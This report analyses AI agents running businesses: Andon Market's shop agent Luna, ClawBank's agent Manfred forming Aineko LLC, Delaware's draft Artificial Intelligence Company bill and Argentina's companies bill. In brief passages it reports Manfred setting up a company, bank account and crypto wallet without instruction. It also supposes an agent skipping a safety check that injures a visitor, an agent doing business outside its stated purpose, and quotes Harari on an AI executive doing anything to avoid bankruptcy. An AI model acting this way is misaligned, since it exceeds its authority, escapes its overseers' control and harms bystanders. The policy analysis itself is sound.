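Andon Market opened in April 2026 in Cow Hollow, an expensive San Francisco neighborhood. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report, describes how Petersson and his co-founder, Axel Backlund, signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and put $100,000 in a bank account. They gave a debit card to Luna, an agent that runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and told it to make a profit.

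Luna designed the brand, chose the stock, and set the prices and opening hours. It found painters and other contractors, advertised jobs and interviewed applicants. It set one worker's pay at $24 an hour and two others' at $22, explaining that the first had more experience. It monitors the shop through security cameras and deals with suppliers by e-mail and phone.

The workers open the shop, fill the shelves, watch for shoplifters and make up for some of Luna's errors. One clerk told IEEE Spectrum, in remarks that Slashdot quotes, "It's almost like I'm running the store". When Luna tells him to check something in the back, he sometimes ignores the instruction to avoid leaving the sales floor unattended. Luna has repeatedly mistaken a built-in electrical cover for a loose coaster and asked him to remove it. Other mistakes have cost money. Luna ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff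 bathroom and then listed them as merchandise. It also mismanaged the work schedule so badly that the shop closed for three days.

People at Andon Labs were involved in the decision when Luna dismissed a worker in August, although the founders have described their businesses as having no human decision-makers. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that the worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and then lost track of it. It had given warnings and arranged extra training, but took no further action until Andon Labs told it to look up its own rules and judge whether the worker was still suitable. Luna first proposed a formal warning and recommended dismissal only after more guidance from the company, according to MENA Startup Digest's *Andon Labs AI Agent Recommends First Employee Firing at San Francisco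 Store*. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

### Who owns the shop and owes its debts

The AI agent Luna legally owns nothing because it is not a legal person, although Andon Market's website called the shop "AI-owned" and one archived page is signed "Luna, Owner". Andon Labs signed the lease, according to Blooloop's *Andon Market*. The company also employs the workers and guarantees their pay, and it wrote in its launch announcement that "no one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone."

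Luna negotiates with suppliers, but the contracts bind Andon Labs, for the same reason that the espresso company was bound by its agent's sales. Andon Labs could hardly refuse to pay for the toilet seat covers by claiming that Luna had exceeded its authority, because it had publicly invited Luna to do "whatever it wanted" with the premises.

| Andon Market | |
|---|---|
| Control in fact | Luna over stock, prices and hiring; Andon Labs over funding and dismissals |
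| Authority in law | Andon Labs |
| Who could switch the agent off | Andon Labs |
| Whose assets answer for a debt | Andon Labs', including but not limited to the shop's account |

The lease alone commits Andon Labs to $270,000 over three years, far more than the company gave Luna. If the shop's account runs out of money, the landlord can still demand the rent from Andon Labs.

The shop had lost $13,000 by late April. In September a reporter from SFGate, a San Francisco news site, saw on the shop's monitors that $60,000 of the $100,000 remained. He wrote that revenue was far below the cost of running the AI. The $40,000 drop probably understates the losses. Five months' rent comes to $37,500, two full-time workers at $22 an hour would cost about the same, and Luna also had to buy stock. Unless sales were much better than the reporter suggests, Andon Labs seems to be paying some of the shop's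 costs with other money.

### Manfred's tax number

On May 1, 2026, ClawBank, a project that builds financial services for AI agents, announced that its agent Manfred had formed a US company without direct instruction. JBizNews reported that ClawBank cited the registration of Aineko LLC in Ohio as evidence. According to Claw Times, Manfred submitted a form to the Internal Revenue Service and within seconds received an employer identification number, the federal tax ID for businesses. It then opened a bank account and a cryptocurrency wallet. Justice Conder, the developer behind ClawBank, said that to the company's knowledge no AI agent had done this before.

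The IRS tells founders to register an LLC with their state before they apply for a tax number. If Aineko exists, it is because Ohio accepted a filing, not because the IRS issued a number. ClawBank has not made clear who became Aineko's member or manager.

The tax application also needed a human. The IRS's *Responsible parties and nominees* requires every applicant other than a government body to name a responsible party, who "must be a person, not an entity". An IRS notice requires this person to have a Social Security number or an individual taxpayer number, including for online applications. If the application followed these rules, Manfred could not name itself, and the form carried the name and number of a human, most plausibly Conder or someone who works with him.

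An agent can do nearly all the paperwork to form a company. *Form Your LLC in Claude*, a walkthrough from the financial services company Meow, describes a founder who had Claude register a Delaware LLC and apply for its tax number. The founder gave a Social Security number, a driver's license and a selfie to a separate identity service, so Claude did not receive them. Claude then continued without further prompts. Manfred may have worked in much the same way. That would be impressive automation, but it would not make Manfred the company's founder in law.

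ClawBank could not have met the rule by naming a friend with no say in the business, because the IRS calls such a person a nominee and does not allow nominees to apply. The responsible party must own or control the company and manage its money, "directly or indirectly". This seems to allow a person to let an agent make every trade while keeping the power to overrule it, since the IRS excludes people who are not authorized to direct the company, such as a child who will inherit from it. Manfred could therefore control the company in practice and the application could still be proper, as long as a human kept legal authority over the company. If no human kept that authority, ClawBank's claim of autonomy would be stronger, but the application would have been improper.

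A zero-member LLC would face the same difficulty after its founder withdrew. A company must report a change of responsible party within 60 days, and the LLC would have no human to name. It would be breaking a tax rule, but that rule does not provide for dissolving a company that breaks it.

It is also unclear who controls Aineko's money. The wallet is self-custodial, which means no bank or exchange holds the cryptocurrency and anyone with the private key can spend it. Perhaps only Manfred's software uses the key, but whoever runs the server could probably copy the key or turn the software off.

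| Manfred and Aineko LLC | |
|---|---|
| Control in fact | Manfred, according to ClawBank |
| Authority in law | Aineko's member or manager, whom ClawBank has not clearly identified |
| Who could switch the agent off | Probably ClawBank or whoever runs the server |
| Whose assets answer for a debt | Aineko's bank account and cryptocurrency |

### An unpaid worker

Suppose Luna prepares the payroll and leaves out 30 hours that a clerk worked at $22 an hour. Under California law Andon Labs owes the clerk $660, because it is the employer and the clerk did the work. The clerk does not have to prove that anyone was careless, and can take the claim to the state's Labor Commissioner without a lawyer.

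Andon Labs could owe more if it had dismissed the clerk. California requires employers to pay dismissed workers their wages immediately. An employer that willfully fails to do so owes an extra day's pay for each day of delay, up to 30 days. If the clerk worked eight-hour days, this penalty could reach $5,280. Andon Labs might argue that a program's mistake was not willful, but that argument would be much weaker if the clerk had complained to a human there and still had not been paid.

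California also lets workers pursue an owner, director, officer or managing agent who caused certain wage violations, but only if that individual is a natural person. A human shop manager who had cut the clerk's hours from the payroll might have been liable under this rule, but Luna cannot be. The clerk could try to sue Petersson or Backlund, but would have to show that they were involved enough to have contributed to the violation. Replacing a manager with software may therefore leave a worker with one fewer person to sue. That matters little to this clerk, because Andon Labs can be expected to pay $660.

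A worker for Aineko would have a harder time getting paid. Suppose Manfred orders a $3,000 website from a freelance designer and never pays. Her contract is with Aineko, which she can sue in Ohio like any other LLC. If she wins, she can ask a court to order the bank to hand over the money in Aineko's account. But if the money is in a self-custodial wallet, no bank holds it, and she would have to find a person who has the key.

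If Aineko had no money, the designer would have to look for a human or another company to pay her. The IRS should have the name of Aineko's responsible party on file, but federal law keeps tax records confidential, and being the responsible party does not by itself make a person liable for the company's debts. She might argue that Manfred was ClawBank's tool and that ClawBank was therefore the customer. ClawBank's announcement that Manfred acted without instructions would be awkward evidence for both sides, because it suggests that nobody at ClawBank ordered the website, but also that nobody was supervising an agent with a bank account.

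### What the backers make it hard to test

Andon Market shows that an agent with a card, an e-mail address and a phone line can hold much of the control over a small shop for months without any change in the law. The hardest part for the agent was remembering what it had already decided, rather than hiring or finding suppliers, and a human had to notice when it forgot. Petersson says agents do best in simple businesses such as vending machines.

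The losses are weaker evidence of what software can do. There was no similar shop under a human manager for comparison, and many new shops lose money. The founders also deliberately made shopping inconvenient by leaving out price tags, so that customers would have to use a telephone to ask Luna for prices. The store lead told Axios that the staff were not pushing sales (*We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to*, 2026). According to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders considered unlikely.

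The shop also cannot show whether outsiders would trust a business backed only by software. The landlord has a lease with Andon Labs, which has also promised the workers full pay. Neither the landlord nor the workers have had to consider whether Luna would pay them if money ran short, or would spend the last $660 on stock in the hope of a better month. Andon Labs was right to protect its workers from that risk, but doing so also rules out the situation in which liability would matter most. Manfred's case could in principle reveal more, because Aineko's creditors might have only Aineko to sue. However, without knowing who owns the company or holds its keys, outsiders cannot tell whether it is a business run by software or a developer's business with automated paperwork.

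In September 2026 Andon Labs began offering its method to others by releasing Pion, an agent meant to run any company, as a research preview with a waiting list. A customer can give Pion access to e-mail, a phone and a bank account. The customer's company, not Andon Labs, would then normally be the employer and the party to the contracts. That company might have no more money than the espresso shop's $30,000.

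## Delaware's draft Artificial Intelligence Company

The law gives authority over Andon Market and Aineko LLC to a human or a company, however much Luna and Manfred decide. Delaware is considering a type of company that an AI agent would manage in law as well as in practice. The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a 36-page draft bill dated June 2, would create the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC) and a regulatory sandbox, a temporary program in which businesses could test AICs under state supervision.

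The idea came from the state's AI Commission. According to Government Technology, Secretary of State Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez told the commission that an AI agent probably could not start an LLC because of the "human touches" in Delaware's procedures, and asked whether the state should allow it. In April 2026, Mark Cuban posted that a state should let anyone form a company with an AI agent and a stablecoin, a cryptocurrency designed to hold a steady value. Spotlight Delaware reported that Governor Matt Meyer replied "On it!" and linked to the sandbox project. The bill's main drafter is John Mark Zeberkiewicz, a corporate lawyer in Wilmington.

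### Getting into the sandbox

Applicants must be entities organized under Delaware law. A Sandbox Committee with ten voting members decides whether to admit them. The secretary of state chairs the committee. The attorney general, the chief justice of the state's Supreme Court and the chair of the AI Commission also have seats. The governor appoints two lawyers and two people with AI experience, and the secretary of state appoints the remaining two members.

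The applicant describes the business it wants an AI agent to run, the risks to customers and the public, and how it would end the test. It must prove that the AIC will have enough capital and swear that it can shut the agent off. It also lists every state law, regulation or licensing requirement it wants to be exempt from. The committee cannot grant an exemption if the agency that enforces the rule objects. It also cannot excuse anyone from criminal law, consumer protection law or civil damages, and no state committee can waive federal law. Patrick Callahan, who chaired the group that proposed the bill, told Spotlight Delaware that the state would learn from the applications which exemptions businesses want.

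The secretary of state's office has ten business days to check an application, consult other agencies and make a recommendation. The committee normally decides within 30 days of the filing and can extend that by 30 days, which still leaves little time to assess a new AI system.

The draft would bar appeals of the committee's decisions, whether approvals or refusals. It excludes them from review under the Administrative Procedures Act, which people usually use to challenge Delaware agencies in court, and states that they are not "otherwise appealable". Neither a refused applicant nor a neighbor who considers an approved test dangerous could appeal.

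A successful applicant forms an AIC, becomes its only member and has 24 months to complete the test. The program lasts 30 months, so an AIC that registered a year after the start would have only 18 months.

An AIC in the sandbox may test its business only with a "counterparty", which the draft defines as an entity, not an individual. The espresso shop could therefore lease machines to offices as an AIC, but it could not sell them to households. This limit would protect consumers, but it is unclear whether the drafters intended it, because another section requires an AIC to tell counterparties how to take a consumer protection complaint to the attorney general.

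### What the state can see and stop

Before an AIC deals with a counterparty, it must disclose its member's identity, the registration number, the test's expected end date and how to complain. It must also disclose that Delaware does not endorse the business and that the AIC and its member have a liability shield. A counterparty that then makes a deal accepts that Delaware's Court of Chancery, which sits without a jury, will hear any dispute.

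The public would learn much less. Records that the state obtains from an applicant or participant, including the periodic reports on a test, are not public records. Officials can share them with other agencies, federal and foreign regulators, and grand juries. The committee must publish a final report and may publish interim ones. The AIC's certificate of formation is public, however. It names the member, describes the company's purpose and states that an AI agent runs the business. An ordinary Delaware LLC does not have to name its members in its certificate.

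The secretary of state, or someone she designates, can immediately suspend a participant and order its AIC dissolved. She needs reasonable grounds to believe that the participant has broken the sandbox rules or the criminal law, engaged in deceptive practices, or gone beyond its approved business, or is about to do so. Conduct "contrary to public policy" is also enough, a phrase that could cover almost anything. The participant can appeal only to the committee, which the secretary of state chairs, and no court reviews the committee's decision.

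This power would let the state stop a runaway program within hours, which no court could reliably do. But a business that the state closed by mistake could not appeal to any independent body.

### One member and an AI manager

Under section 81-301, the manager runs the AIC's business and is "an agent of the AIC". The manager is always an AI agent, which the draft defines as software that makes autonomous decisions and acts on predetermined goals without routine human supervision. Because only a person can legally be an agent, the draft counts an AI agent as a "person" wherever that word refers to an AIC's manager. If Luna managed an AIC, its signature would bind the company, but the company would own the property and owe the debts.

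An AIC has exactly one member and dissolves if it has none. No AIC can be a member of another. These rules exclude the two structures that Bayern proposed for removing humans altogether, the memberless LLC and the pair of companies that own each other. However, the member can be an ordinary LLC whose owner never looks at the business. Each AIC must give its registered agent the name of a human who represents the member, but the draft does not require this person to supervise anything.

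The member appoints the AI agent, can change its training and can dissolve the company at any time. If the AIC loses its agent, the member must run the business itself and appoint a new agent within 30 days. The operating agreement must summarize the agent's structure, abilities and training.

The AI agent must document "any action" it takes in a signed record. The draft does not define "action" or require the agent to give reasons, so an entry showing only that it paid a supplier $4,000 might be enough. The sandbox participant must keep these records for at least two years after the test.

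An AIC can have any lawful purpose except banking. Its powers extend only to the business described in its statement of purpose, which must be reasonably detailed. It pays the state $1,000 a year in tax.

Only the member can sue in the AIC's name. If a supplier failed to deliver 50 coffee machines, the agent could not take the supplier to court unless the member agreed to bring the case. The member also owes the AIC duties of loyalty and care, but is unlikely to sue itself for breaching them. The rule conflicts with supporters' descriptions of the bill. *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) says that an AIC can sue "at the agent's direction", and Zeberkiewicz told Spotlight Delaware that agents could file lawsuits.

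### What the agent knows and intends

Section 81-103 creates two presumptions that make it easier to prove what an AIC knew or intended. The AI agent and the AIC are presumed to know any fact that the agent possesses, retains or can derive from its "structure, abilities, and training". The agent is also presumed to intend its acts and any consequences that an ordinarily prudent human would have foreseen.

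Suppose a supplier mistakenly offers coffee machines at $12 instead of $1,200, and an AIC's agent orders 500. The majority in *B2C2 v Quoine* asked what the programmer knew, which would reveal little about an agent that learns. A court applying the draft would ask what the agent could work out. A current language model could easily recognize that price as an error, so the supplier would have a good argument for canceling the sale. The AIC's owner would gain nothing by failing to understand how the agent makes decisions.

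The presumption of knowledge is very broad, because a model trained on much of the public internet can derive a vast number of facts. An AIC might be presumed to know about a safety recall that its agent never considered. The presumption would also cover a policy that the agent had written, stored and then lost track of, as Luna did with its attendance rules. The draft is unclear on whether the AIC could rebut the presumption by proving that the agent had overlooked the fact. One subsection uses the word "presumed", which usually allows contrary evidence, but another treats the same facts as ones the AIC "is deemed to know", which usually rules it out.

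The presumption of intent covers any foreseeable harm that the agent caused, so it could make a careless act count as intentional. This might help a victim claim punitive damages, but liability insurance commonly excludes harm that the insured intended, so an insurer could cite the presumption to refuse payment. The D&O Diary's *Brave New World*, a post on a blog about liability insurance for directors and officers, describes the AIC as arguably "an entirely new challenge" for that industry.

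Neither presumption applies to the member. The presumptions also would not settle a federal case, such as a spoofing prosecution, because federal law determines what the government must prove.

### The five-part capital test

The protection of the member depends partly on whether the AIC is "adequately capitalized". It has to meet all five of these conditions:

1. It can continue as a going concern, meaning that it can stay in business.
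2. It has sufficient capital for the kind of business it does.
3. It can pay its debts as they become due.
4. Its assets exceed its liabilities plus a minimum capital amount. Liabilities include contingent ones, which depend on a future event such as losing a lawsuit.
5. Its cash and short-term securities at least equal the minimum capital amount.

Money that the AIC has pledged as collateral does not count as cash, and cryptocurrency in a wallet like Manfred's probably would not either.

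The secretary of state sets the minimum, but the draft contains no figure or formula and does not specify whether every AIC would have the same minimum. A $10,000 minimum would do little for an injured person, while a $10 million minimum would exclude most start-ups. The second condition could compensate for a low minimum, because a court might find that a dangerous business needed more. But it would then be hard for members to know in advance whether they were protected.

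Section 81-402 requires the member to provide the initial capital in cash or short-term securities and to add more "as necessary to keep the AIC adequately capitalized". Under section 81-403 a creditor can enforce this duty on the AIC's behalf. The owner of an ordinary Delaware LLC has no such duty unless they agree to it. The AIC also cannot pay money out to its member if the payment would leave it short of capital.

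### The member's shield

Section 81-303 begins with the ordinary rule that a member does not owe the company's debts solely because it is the member. It then adds a protection that LLC law lacks. If the AIC was adequately capitalized at the time of the alleged wrong, a plaintiff could not hold the member liable under agency law or solely because the AIC was the member's instrument. Courts deciding whether to pierce an ordinary company's veil treat adequate capital as only one factor in the owner's favor.

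The member is liable in two situations even if the AIC has enough capital. The first is when the member used the AIC for fraud or a willful violation of law. "Willful" covers a person who should have known that the law prohibited that kind of conduct, so it includes some carelessness. But the member must have "used" the AIC for the violation, and a member whose agent broke the law unprompted would argue that it had not. The second situation is when the member caused or allowed the AIC to do business that the member knew, or should have known, was outside the statement of purpose.

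The draft also leaves a member liable for its own conduct under other law. A member that put an untested agent in charge of dangerous equipment could be sued for negligence, no matter how much capital the AIC had.

### A burst boiler and a $2 million injury

Suppose the secretary of state has set the minimum capital at $250,000. A Delaware LLC forms an AIC to lease and service coffee machines in Wilmington offices. The AIC has $300,000 in cash, no other assets and no debts, and it meets the other conditions of the test. To save money, its agent tells a contractor to skip a pressure check. A boiler bursts and burns a visitor to one of the offices, who wins a $2 million judgment against the AIC. As an individual, she could not have been a counterparty, and she never saw the disclosures.

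Because the AIC was adequately capitalized at the time of the accident, the visitor cannot argue that it was merely the member's instrument or agent. The AIC owes her $2 million, and she collects the $300,000 it has. Whether she can get the remaining $1.7 million depends on the member's duty to add capital. With the $2 million liability, the AIC needs more than $2.25 million in assets to pass the capitalization test again. Read literally, the draft would require the member to contribute more than $1.95 million, and the visitor, as a creditor, could enforce that duty and recover the full $2 million.

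But section 81-303 also protects the member from owing the AIC's debts "directly or indirectly, by way of contribution or otherwise". A judge would have to reconcile this protection with the duty to add capital. If the member always had to add enough capital to cover a judgment, its liability would hardly be limited, and Zeberkiewicz has said the new company's purpose is to protect owners. A judge might therefore decide that the duty covers only the capital the AIC needs to stay in business, and that the member may close the company instead. The visitor would then lose 85 percent of her award. Jenkins (2026), in *Alternative Entities*, reports that the law professor Ann Lipton has questioned whether an AIC would give its owners the intended protection, and the duty to add capital is one reason to doubt that it would.

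If the member had let the AIC's cash fall to $100,000 before the accident, the visitor would take that money and have a strong claim against the member for at least the $150,000 that was already missing. She could also argue that the AIC was the member's instrument or agent. If she succeeded, the member would owe her the other $1.75 million. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez write that the shield does not apply if the member fails to capitalize the company, but the draft only allows her to make these arguments, and she would still have to prove them. Agency depends on control, and the member would point out that software made every decision. She could answer that the member chose the software and could have retrained or replaced it at any time.

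Finally, suppose the AIC had its $300,000, but its agent had spent three months repairing steam boilers for laundries and the visitor was injured when one exploded. The AIC's statement of purpose covers only coffee machines. The member should have known about the boiler work, because it can read all the AIC's records and they list 40 boiler repairs. The member is therefore liable despite the AIC's capital, and the visitor can pursue it for the remaining $1.7 million. If the agent had accepted its first boiler job at 2 a.m. and the boiler had exploded at 9 a.m., the member would probably keep its protection.

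The agent's records would be important evidence in such a case. *Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company*, a lawyer's commentary from The Innovation Attorney, asks whether the log could defeat the liability shield. A member can reduce that risk by reading the log regularly, which is presumably what the drafters want. The member could also write a broader statement of purpose, such as "servicing commercial equipment", if the state accepted that as detailed enough.

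In all three versions, a claim against the member can recover no more than the member owns. An applicant must prove that it is itself adequately capitalized, but the draft defines that term only for AICs and does not require the applicant to keep its capital after admission. A wealthy corporation could create a small LLC to be the AIC's member. The visitor might win against that LLC and then have to pierce its veil, under ordinary law, to reach the corporation's money.

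### Other problems in the drafting

The draft is inconsistent about who can be a member. The company chapter allows individuals, but under the sandbox chapter only entities can apply, and the successful applicant must be the AIC's sole member. The sandbox chapter prevails, so no individual could own an AIC during the program. The wider definition was probably written with a permanent law in mind. Patibanda-Sanchez told the AI Commission that she wants the company form to be available outside the sandbox if the tests go well.

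The member's right to reimbursement from the AIC also seems too broad. An AIC must reimburse its member for amounts the member incurs in lawsuits because of its position as member, unless the member breached its duties of loyalty and care or took an improper payment. There is no exception for a failure to add capital, so a member forced by a creditor to contribute $150,000 might ask the AIC to return the money. Courts would surely try to avoid that result, but the drafters could prevent it by adding an exception for this failure.

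The draft's dates also fit together poorly. If the governor signed the act on June 30, 2027, the sandbox would open by December 30 and close 30 months later, at the end of June 2030, when the whole act expired. The committee would have another six months to publish its final report, but the provision requiring the report would have expired. An AIC that was closing down could also give unknown creditors three years to sue, and the draft does not specify which rules would govern their claims after the act expired. The legislature could extend the act, but it might have to decide before receiving the final report.

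### The supporters' case

John Nay, who wrote the Fortune commentary with Patibanda-Sanchez, is the chief executive of Norm Ai and co-wrote the 2023 Science article that favored a legal form for AI-led companies over a ban. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez expect software to make contracts and pay suppliers whether or not legislators approve. They argue that a legal identity makes the software's conduct traceable and gives victims "a defined target" for claims. The required capital would help pay those claims, and the state could monitor the companies and close them down. They warn that without such a law, the activity will move offshore or onto anonymous systems that no court can reach.

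Traceability would help someone dealing with an agent like Manfred, whose company has no clearly identified owner. It matters less when a known business uses the agent. Air Canada's customer, for example, knew whom to sue, although Callahan told the commission that no clear party is accountable when AI agents' transactions go wrong. And a developer who wanted to stay anonymous would be unlikely to apply to a committee that includes the attorney general.

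The capital requirement is a stronger argument, because Delaware has no minimum for ordinary LLCs. The espresso shop with $30,000 could not have become an AIC under a $250,000 minimum. But the minimum is a poor substitute for insurance, which the draft leaves optional, because capital of $250,000 covers no more than that amount of harm, while an insurer can cover an injury many times larger than the premium.

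The state would learn something from watching these companies, but all of them would have volunteered, raised capital and agreed to trade only with other entities. Good results from them would be weak evidence of how AI-run companies would perform if they sold to the public without a supervisor. The state would learn more if the committee also required participants to report every case in which a human had to step in, which the draft would allow it to do.

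### The liability shield and Comer's letter

Andrew Baker, a law professor at UC Berkeley, told the Financial Times that the shield seemed too generous and its justification underdeveloped, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). Jenkins, who writes about corporate law, asks why anyone would want a company designed to protect "the owners of Skynet", the hostile AI in the Terminator films. Zeberkiewicz answers that the AIC works "like any limited liability company".

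That answer is only partly right. The AIC's member has heavier duties than the owner of an ordinary LLC, including the duty to add capital, and is liable for business outside the stated purpose. But the member also gets a guarantee, which an ordinary owner does not, that adequate capital will defeat claims based on agency or instrumentality. Baker's objection is most convincing on this point. The usual case for limited liability depends on investors not running the business, but an AIC's only investor chooses the software that runs it and can change that software at will. The drafters could keep the ordinary LLC rule and delete the extra protection. They would then have to attract applicants with exemptions and legal certainty, because Zeberkiewicz described the shield as the incentive for joining.

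Concern about the shield has also reached Congress. On October 26, 2026, Representative James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Meyer asking for documents about the AIC, including details of safety assessments and industry's involvement. He warned that his investigation could lead to federal legislation restricting state AI initiatives. TechSpot reports that the governor's office was reviewing the letter. Supporters can reply that the company itself could always be sued and that its owner would be liable for fraud, but neither would cover the full loss of someone whose claim was larger than the company's capital and who could prove only that the agent had made a mistake.

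Courts outside Delaware might not fully respect the shield. The Innovation Attorney notes that scholars question whether another state's court would defer to Delaware law when an AIC had injured one of that state's residents. The sandbox gives businesses access only to Delaware's market unless the committee reaches agreements with other regulators, so this problem would grow mainly if the AIC became permanent.

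### Norm Ai, state revenue and secrecy

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez describe the AIC framework as part of a public-private partnership "led by Norm Ai", a company that sells software for checking whether AI systems comply with rules. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* notes that one author of the commentary would run the program and the other founded a firm that helped design it. The Innovation Attorney explains that Norm Ai's software checks each action an agent takes against set limits and produces a record, which could satisfy the requirement to document everything. Norm Ai would therefore profit if AICs became common.

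The two authors did disclose their positions, and Delaware has long relied on private lawyers to draft its company law. The draft does not require an AIC to use Norm Ai's products, and it is unclear how much of the text Norm Ai influenced. At the end of June, Spotlight Delaware could not establish whether any large company had asked for the bill, and the Fortune commentary announcing the partnership appeared two weeks later. The documents Comer has requested could answer that question. A rule barring firms that helped write the program from supplying its participants would remove much of the suspicion.

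The state has a financial interest too. Company taxes and fees bring in more than $2 billion a year, about a third of Delaware's revenue, and Patibanda-Sanchez told the commission that a new type of company would be "a huge benefit". This fits LoPucki's prediction that states would compete for the fees of companies run by software. The tax in the draft would bring in little at first, since even 10,000 AICs would pay only $10 million a year, about half a percent of what Delaware now collects from companies. The temptation to put revenue first would come later, when the secretary of state had to choose between a high minimum that protected victims and a low one that attracted more companies.

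Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, points out that the draft would exempt certain records from Delaware's Freedom of Information Act. Some secrecy is defensible, since businesses may report failures more frankly if competitors and journalists cannot read the reports. Counterparties would get their own disclosures, but the office visitor in the boiler example would get none and could not find out whether the same agent had skipped pressure checks before. The committee could publish a short account of each accident without revealing how the software worked. The draft permits this in interim reports but does not require it, although lawmakers intend the program to produce evidence.

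### Status in December 2026

The bill is still a draft. Quinn reported on November 19 that nobody had introduced it in the General Assembly, and *Delaware Wants to Let AI Run Companies* (Clark, 2026) still described it as a proposal on December 1. State Representative Cyndie Romer, who sits on the sandbox subcommittee, told Spotlight Delaware that the legislature would not consider it until 2027.

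Because the bill imposes a tax and fees, it needs the votes of three-fifths of all members in each chamber (25 of 41 representatives and 13 of 21 senators). If it passes, the program could take up to six months to open. Until then, anyone in Delaware who wants an AI agent to run a business has to use an ordinary company, which does not have to hold capital, keep a log or be overseen by a committee.

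## Argentina's plan for non-human companies and the US bans on AI personhood

Delaware's draft still requires one member for every AI-run company. In the first week of June 2026, President Javier Milei of Argentina proposed in the Financial Times to do without human owners as well. AI agents or robots would operate what he called a "non-human corporation". "Human shareholders may participate, but are not required," he wrote, as quoted in The Irish Times' *Argentina’s AI chief executives are a scary thought*. Several US states have passed laws that bar AI from being a legal person. These laws barely overlap with Milei's proposal, because he wants to change who may own and run a company, while they deny AI a status that an AI-run company does not need.

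### What Milei promised

Milei argued that AI agents are useful only if they exercise their own judgment in unpredictable conditions, which creates real risks, so he called limited liability "a precondition for their existence". He compared his plan to the founding of the Dutch East India Company in 1602. According to PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss*, shareholders could choose which corporate governance law applied to them, but would have to disclose the company's ultimate beneficial owners.

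He cited the *Sarcuni* case as an example of the law failing autonomous organizations. In that case, a California court let a claim proceed against bZx token holders as partners. The example is weak because the founders could have protected the token holders by registering an ordinary LLC. Argentina's present law does not, however, allow a company with no people behind it. El Cronista explains that under that law, companies must be made up of persons, either humans or legal persons that humans represent.

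### What the bill provides

The government had sent its companies bill to Congress on May 29, a few days before the article appeared. The bill would replace a law in force since 1972, and it is less radical than the article. Under article 1 of the bill, Poder Ejecutivo Nacional's *Ley General de Sociedades* (2026), a company exists when "one or more persons" commit themselves to contribute to it, share in its benefits and bear its losses. The bill does not make software a person, so an agent could not found a company or hold its shares. But a company can be a shareholder, and according to Marval's *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*, one single-member company could own another. Human shareholders would be optional only in the sense that another company could take their place, which is already true of a Delaware LLC.

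The bill deals with AI-run business in two places, which press reports have often treated as one. The first covers the automated company, which does business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and needs no employees. Its name must include the word "Automated". The second is a chapter (articles 258 to 265) that creates a new type of company for decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs), called the Decentralized Autonomous Operational Company.

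A DAO of this type issues its shares as tokens. Its founding document must name a promoter, the person who signs it and sets up the company, and must explain how the software ensures that only identified people can acquire tokens. The administrators must be human, and the public registry records their appointment and removal. If a fault in the DAO's software sends $400,000 of customers' money to the wrong address, the company is liable for the loss with its assets, because the bill expressly covers damage that the software causes. An administrator is liable for intentional harm, for abusing the office, or for breaking the law or the company's rules or instructions. The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026) describes the promoter's unlimited liability as another human safeguard. But that liability ends once the company is properly registered, so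 it would not help customers who lost their money a year after registration.

Supervisors could demand information about how the DAO's technology works, but would need a court order for parts protected as trade secrets or intellectual property. The DAO would have to keep records from which its finances could be reconstructed at any later date. If it had to register with Argentina's anti-money-laundering agency, one of its representatives would have to serve as compliance officer. It would have to dissolve if its main software could never run again, or if someone changed the code so that it no longer identified the members.

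The automated company has fewer safeguards. iProfesional's *El Gobierno dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana* (2026) reports that the bill let companies leave administrative decisions to AI without specifying that a human must be responsible. According to Marval, registries and enforcement authorities also could not issue rules that restrict the new law or add conditions to it. A registry therefore could not require automated companies to carry insurance on its own initiative.

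### The government's retreat

Federico Sturzenegger, the deregulation minister behind the bill, defended it in the Senate on June 24. The debate then stalled until August, when the governing party revived it, according to Ybarra's *Senado* (2026). Much of the opposition had little to do with AI. At a hearing described in La Prensa's *El Senado retomó el debate sobre reforma de la Ley de Sociedades* (2026), officials from two provinces objected that the bill would take over the provinces' registry powers.

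On August 19 Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing party in the Senate, announced that automated companies would need someone responsible for them after all. She spoke of "concrete, physical, human" control, but the wording she gave would only require a company's administration to include at least one legal person competent to control automated systems. A legal person can be a company, and that company could leave its own decisions to software. Unless the final wording also requires a human, the change may do no more than give victims a second company to sue.

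El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026) reported on August 20 that the bill was still in committee. No vote appears to have followed.

A separate bill in the lower house, the Cámara de Diputados, would close the gap that Bullrich's formula leaves. The *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana* would require every automated company to have a human resident in Argentina who answers for the system's lawful operation and for the company's obligations to workers, consumers and the tax authority. Each company would have to keep records for auditing important automated decisions, and those above a certain size or level of risk would have to insure against harm to others.

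If the post of responsible human stays empty for more than 30 days, limited liability is suspended for obligations that arise during the vacancy, and the administrators and owners who allowed it owe those debts personally. Suppose the espresso shop were an Argentine automated company. Its responsible human resigns on March 1 and is not replaced, and in April the agent sells the 2,000 machines that do not exist. An owner who knew about the vacancy would owe the $370,000 that the shop could not pay. An owner who did not know because he had stopped reading the company's mail might argue that he never "consented to or tolerated" the vacancy, but it is unclear from the text whether that argument would succeed.

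### Harari's objection and Milei's reply

The historian Yuval Noah Harari answered Milei in the Financial Times, and La Nación (2026) covered the reply on June 8. He was alarmed mainly because a non-human corporation could, like any company, own assets, sue people and donate to political campaigns, and because it is unclear what could restrain an AI chief executive. Bankruptcy would be "equivalent to its death", Harari wrote, so the AI would presumably do anything to avoid bankruptcy. He warned that a country could end up as an "AI state" whose people were in effect ruled by such companies. He also pointed out that Milei's own historical example, the Dutch East India Company, burned the port of Jayakarta in 1619 and went on to rule the region as a private empire.

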